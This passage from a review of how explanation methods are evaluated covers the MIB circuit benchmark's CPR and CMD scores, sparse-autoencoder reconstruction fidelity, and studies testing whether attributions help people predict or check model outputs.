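*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), standardised these choices. It pairs each prompt with a fixed alternative, such as the same question with the options in a different order, and takes the replacement activations from that alternative. The tasks are GPT-2's name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

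The benchmark doesn't judge a method by a single circuit. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and draws a curve like the fidelity-sparsity curves for inputs. It then calculates two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards parts that help the model get the right answer.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, so it rewards circuits that match the model, including any parts that work against the right answer.

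These are some of the CMD scores:

| How the method chose parts | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Connections, plain gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Whole units, plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
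| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The gradient methods estimate the effect of replacing each part. Choosing whole units did worse because choosing a unit includes all its outgoing connections. Information flow routes, which selects connections between similar activations without estimating the effect of replacing them, did worse than random in two of the four columns.

If random circuits preserve nothing until they contain half of the connections, and faithfulness then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. Judging by their scores, random circuits therefore seem almost useless even at half the size of the model.

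But the areas give little weight to the small circuits that people could study, because circuits with less than 5% of the connections cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits preserved nothing at 2% and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as the best GPT-2 score in the table. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes summaries that give small circuits more weight.

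CPR has a different weakness, which is that it can reward circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. An entry that averaged four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. On average, its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 puts CMD at 1.43 or more.

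*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for finding components that work against the right answer, since including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. The objection is strongest for small circuits, which may contain such components without the ones they normally counteract.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit and calculated the chance that each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 in the version shown in the table and 0.81 in another version, while random ranking scored 0.44. Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect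 of replacing many at once.

### Equal-sized circuits and circuits for other tasks

Of two circuits of equal size, the more faithful one may give worse answers. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic methods had found for four tasks. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for one task, a correct answer. When they replaced the removed activations with activations from other prompts, the more faithful circuit gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Across all methods, the rate was 18.0% with this replacement, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros.

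Many of the errors at the 18.0% rate were probably near-ties, since the chosen circuit's answers were worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method, in a test with 100 prompts. The higher rates are partly due to a mismatch, because the test of answers always used activations from other prompts.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the replacements cause errors. Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored the original activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so a suitable one usually exists, but a typical one might not work. Like off-distribution inputs, the replacements give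 the retained parts signals they wouldn't normally get.

A random baseline helps here too, but beating it isn't enough. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat every one of 100 random sets with the same number of connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) added a more demanding comparison with circuits for other tasks. It covered six tasks and five models, with circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. Removing such a circuit usually did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. But with integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Addition and science questions may share components that the model needs for almost any task.

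Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied between examples. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's overall circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani found that learned features in Gemma 2 2B were much like neurons in both respects.

Another way to get smaller circuits is to change the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights set to zero. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss, and removing these circuits severely impaired performance. Like training on masked text, this method doesn't help with existing models.

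### Reconstruction fidelity in sparse autoencoders

"Fidelity" and "sparsity" have a second meaning in work on sparse autoencoders. Fidelity often means how closely the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, and sparsity means how many learned features are active at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures sparsity by L₀, the average number of active features, and compares autoencoders with an L₀ of 80 and 160. A lower L₀ is sparser. One of its measures of fidelity is

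variance explained = 1 − (squared reconstruction error)/(total variance of the activations)

which is 1 for a perfect copy. The paper cautions that this measure ignores what the errors do to the model's output.

A high score therefore can't show that an attribution is good. The score isn't tied to any particular output, and a feature can help copy an activation without affecting the next token. The part the autoencoder fails to copy may also be important. In the study by Marks and colleagues, that part accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance, but removing it from the stream of activations that connects the layers severely disrupted the model.

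Variance explained can look high because of a single dominant direction in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides larger errors in other directions. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. With w at 0.9, an autoencoder that leaves 3% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 30% of the remaining variance unexplained.

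*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and the same L₀ but preserve different information. For example, one might preserve whether a noun is plural but lose the tense, while the other does the opposite. Only the first would help explain why the model wrote "are" instead of "is".

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial activations made from known features. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for changing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Better reconstruction also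 doesn't always mean more useful features. *SAEBench* (2025) found that one design was much better at separating concepts even though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

Testing whether features control an output requires changing them and running the model. In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues swapped selected features between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as a simple algorithm predicted. For Gemma 2's answers to easy science questions, the prediction was right 82% of the time when they swapped ordinary neurons and 70% when they swapped an autoencoder's features, averaged over layers.

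## Studies with people

Researchers value sparsity because they expect people to understand short explanations better. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses sparsity to measure how easily a user understands an explanation, but does not test this on users. Experiments with participants only partly support this expectation, and they give little reason to assume that the explanation with the best fidelity score will be the most useful.

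### Fewer features and shorter highlights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Only some participants saw the weight of each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

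In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. But seeing the two-feature model with its weights didn't lead people to follow the model more closely, even though following it exactly would have improved their estimates on average.

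The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this kind of mistake less than people who didn't. The number of features had no strong effect. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the odd layout, so the weights had probably distracted people from it.

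The short explanation in these experiments left nothing out, because the two-feature model used only two features. An attribution that shows the top two of eight features leaves out the effect of the other six, so its readers may not get the same benefit.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found no evidence that explanation length mattered in a different task. Their 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, with 1 to 19 features shown, and chose the model they thought was more accurate. They chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 54.8% with random scores and 50.9% with the weights of a simple linear model. Because the explanations helped so little, length had hardly any benefit to affect, which makes the study a poor test of length.

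Two studies varied how much of a text people saw highlighted. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked 445 crowd workers to guess a neural network's predictions for film reviews, which they could read with either 10 or 20 words highlighted. Doubling the number of highlighted words barely changed their accuracy, which was 85% with 10 words and 84% with 20, averaged over four sets of attributions. Another group did the same task with messages about Christianity or atheism, and was right 75% of the time with 10 words and 76% with 20.

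Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, showed 110 crowd workers between 10% and 50% of the words in 100 film reviews, hid the rest, and asked them to guess the sentiment. The words were selected by a model trained to classify reviews from a limited share of their text. At 10%, people were right 61% of the time with the model's words and 63% with random words. The model's words did better than random ones at greater lengths, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 40%.

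This is a keep-only test with people in place of the model. It measures how much text people need to recognise a sentiment, which may be more than the model needs. Shen and colleagues also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so a worker could match the model's prediction just by understanding the review. The result at 10% may be due more to which words were kept than to how many. These reviews are long, so 10% is usually dozens of words, and a better selection of that length might have been enough for people to recognise the sentiment.

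### Fidelity scores and human performance

Nguyen also compared the workers' guesses with AOPC, calculated by deleting the ten highest-scoring words one after another. These are the results for film reviews:

| How the words were chosen | AOPC | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 52% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 0.21 | 80% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 0.24 | 85% |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 85% |
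| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.24 | 87% |

Both AOPC and the workers' guesses showed that random words are useless as explanations and that LIME needs enough altered copies of the text. In a further test, replacing eight of the gradient method's ten words with random ones lowered AOPC from 0.26 to 0.04 and the workers' correct guesses from 86% to 65%.

The relationship is much weaker for individual explanations. The correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on film reviews, depending on the true label and whether the network was right, and from −0.16 to 0.34 on the messages. These figures include the random explanations, which any reasonable score should rank low, so they don't show that AOPC can identify the better of two good explanations.

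One message illustrates how a faithful explanation can fail. The network assigned it to the Christianity group, and the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting a small share of the words changed the prediction. But it was clear from its text that the message came from the atheism group, so workers guessed "atheism". They could not have known that "thank" and "mail" were more common in the Christianity group's messages.

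*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested heatmaps for photographs and found correlations of at most 0.22 between automatic scores and human performance. These scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object. They therefore measure plausibility, so the low correlations are not evidence against removal tests.

In the rest of the study, the researchers showed 320 people a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap. One of the heatmap methods, Extremal Perturbation, searches for a fixed share of the pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence as high as possible, so it optimises something close to sufficiency at a fixed sparsity.

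| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation made little difference on ImageNet and made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog without showing which detail identified the breed. People who saw explanations tended to accept the wrong label for dog photographs altered to fool the classifier.

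Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, directly compared usefulness with a removal score. Their 1,150 participants studied 15 photographs along with a classifier's predictions, in three rounds of five. Some participants also saw heatmaps with these photographs. After each round, participants predicted the classifier's output for seven new photographs. They saw no heatmaps during this test, which matters because a heatmap could give away the prediction without teaching them anything about the model.

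In three tasks, people predicted a classifier's output. The first classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy from about 62% to 82%. The second sorted leaves into two plant families, and three gradient-based methods helped, but less. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would be useful. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. With six methods and only two tasks where heatmaps helped, this is weak evidence that fidelity does harm, but it is a good reason not to assume that the method with the best deletion score will help people most. The score may also be a poor measure of fidelity, because deleting parts of an input can produce inputs unfamiliar to the model. It also applies to one prediction at a time, whereas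 the participants had to learn a general rule.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether simpler heatmaps were more useful, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for huskies and wolves, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. As in the study by Samek and colleagues, file size measures noise more than sparsity. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions predicted failure better than file size did. A heatmap can direct attention to a fox's ears, but it doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered.

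### Testing the words that people highlight

Some data sets include passages that people marked as the reasons for a label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied removal tests to these human highlights on six data sets. They subtract the usual sufficiency score from one, so higher is better for both measures. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Sufficiency was higher, but on five of the six data sets it was lower for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. (ICE's results for language models also had almost no correlation with human highlights.)

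Individual examples show several ways in which human highlights can get a low score:

| Text | What people highlighted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment containing two personal attacks | One of the attacks | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| A passage about an album, and a claim about its release year | A selection without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| "A man sits on a couch…" and "The man is laying down on the couch" | "sits" and "laying" | 0.002 | 0.999 |
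| A harmless comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 |

The first comment is another case of the OR model, because the remaining attack is enough for the prediction. In the second example, the annotator left out information that the model needed. Carton and colleagues say the third result occurred because the model hadn't learned that "sits" contradicts "laying". The two words alone are also unlike any sentence pair in the training data, which may have contributed. In the last example, the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so highlighting nothing looks sufficient. To correct for this, the researchers rescale both scores, much as ICE does.

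These results count against using human highlights as the correct answer when testing fidelity, but they don't refute sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Those two measures concern the evidence the model uses, whereas the highlights record the evidence that convinced a person. A low score can mean the annotators missed something useful or the model relied on something else. For example, highlights that omit "Posting" should score badly on Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, which relied on that word.

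Highlights can be good evidence for the right label and still get a low sufficiency score. Sufficiency compares the model's output on the highlighted text with its original prediction, so the score falls when the model corrects a mistake. On MultiRC, a set of questions about passages, sufficiency was 0.85, yet RoBERTa became more accurate when it saw only the highlighted text.

Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the highlights to see how quickly the scores fell. On the three tasks with a single text, including film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, which suggests that the highlights repeated the same evidence and that people had marked more than the model needed. On the three tasks that paired a text with a question or claim, sufficiency fell quickly, so shortening those highlights would do more damage.

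### Predicting, checking and preferring

These studies measure different outcomes, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. If people can predict a model's output on new inputs, they have learned something about its behaviour, though not necessarily how it works. If they can tell when the model is wrong, the explanation helps them decide when to rely on it, but their own knowledge of the subject also matters. These two abilities can conflict, as they did in the apartment experiments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* that different methods had different strengths across three tasks with people.

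A preference for an explanation shows only that people find it appealing or believe it is helpful. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users choose which words or phrases are scored together. Ten people used it to explain a language model's answers, and four experts compared the results with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time, but the study didn't test whether these helped them predict the model's behavior.

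In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people rated explanations of a system that detects fake reviews. They rated explanations written by a language model higher than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction and perceived trust. The researchers had based the language model's instructions on interviews about how people spot fake reviews, so its explanations were designed to be plausible. The ratings don't measure whether the explanations match what the detector does.

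Few studies from 2025 or 2026 have tested attributions for language models on people, and none appears to have varied the length of the highlights. The closest evidence on checking a language model's answers comes from *HoT* (2025), in which the model itself marks the facts it refers to. These marks are part of the generated text, not attribution scores. The study had 63 students judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct:

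| | Average time | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |

The highlights saved time but made students more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A study that measured only speed or accuracy on correct answers would not have shown that students accepted more wrong ones.

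Replacing participants with a language model would make such studies cheaper, but the results can be badly wrong. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people used explanations to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. A language model standing in for the participants was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same kind of explanations did little better than guessing.
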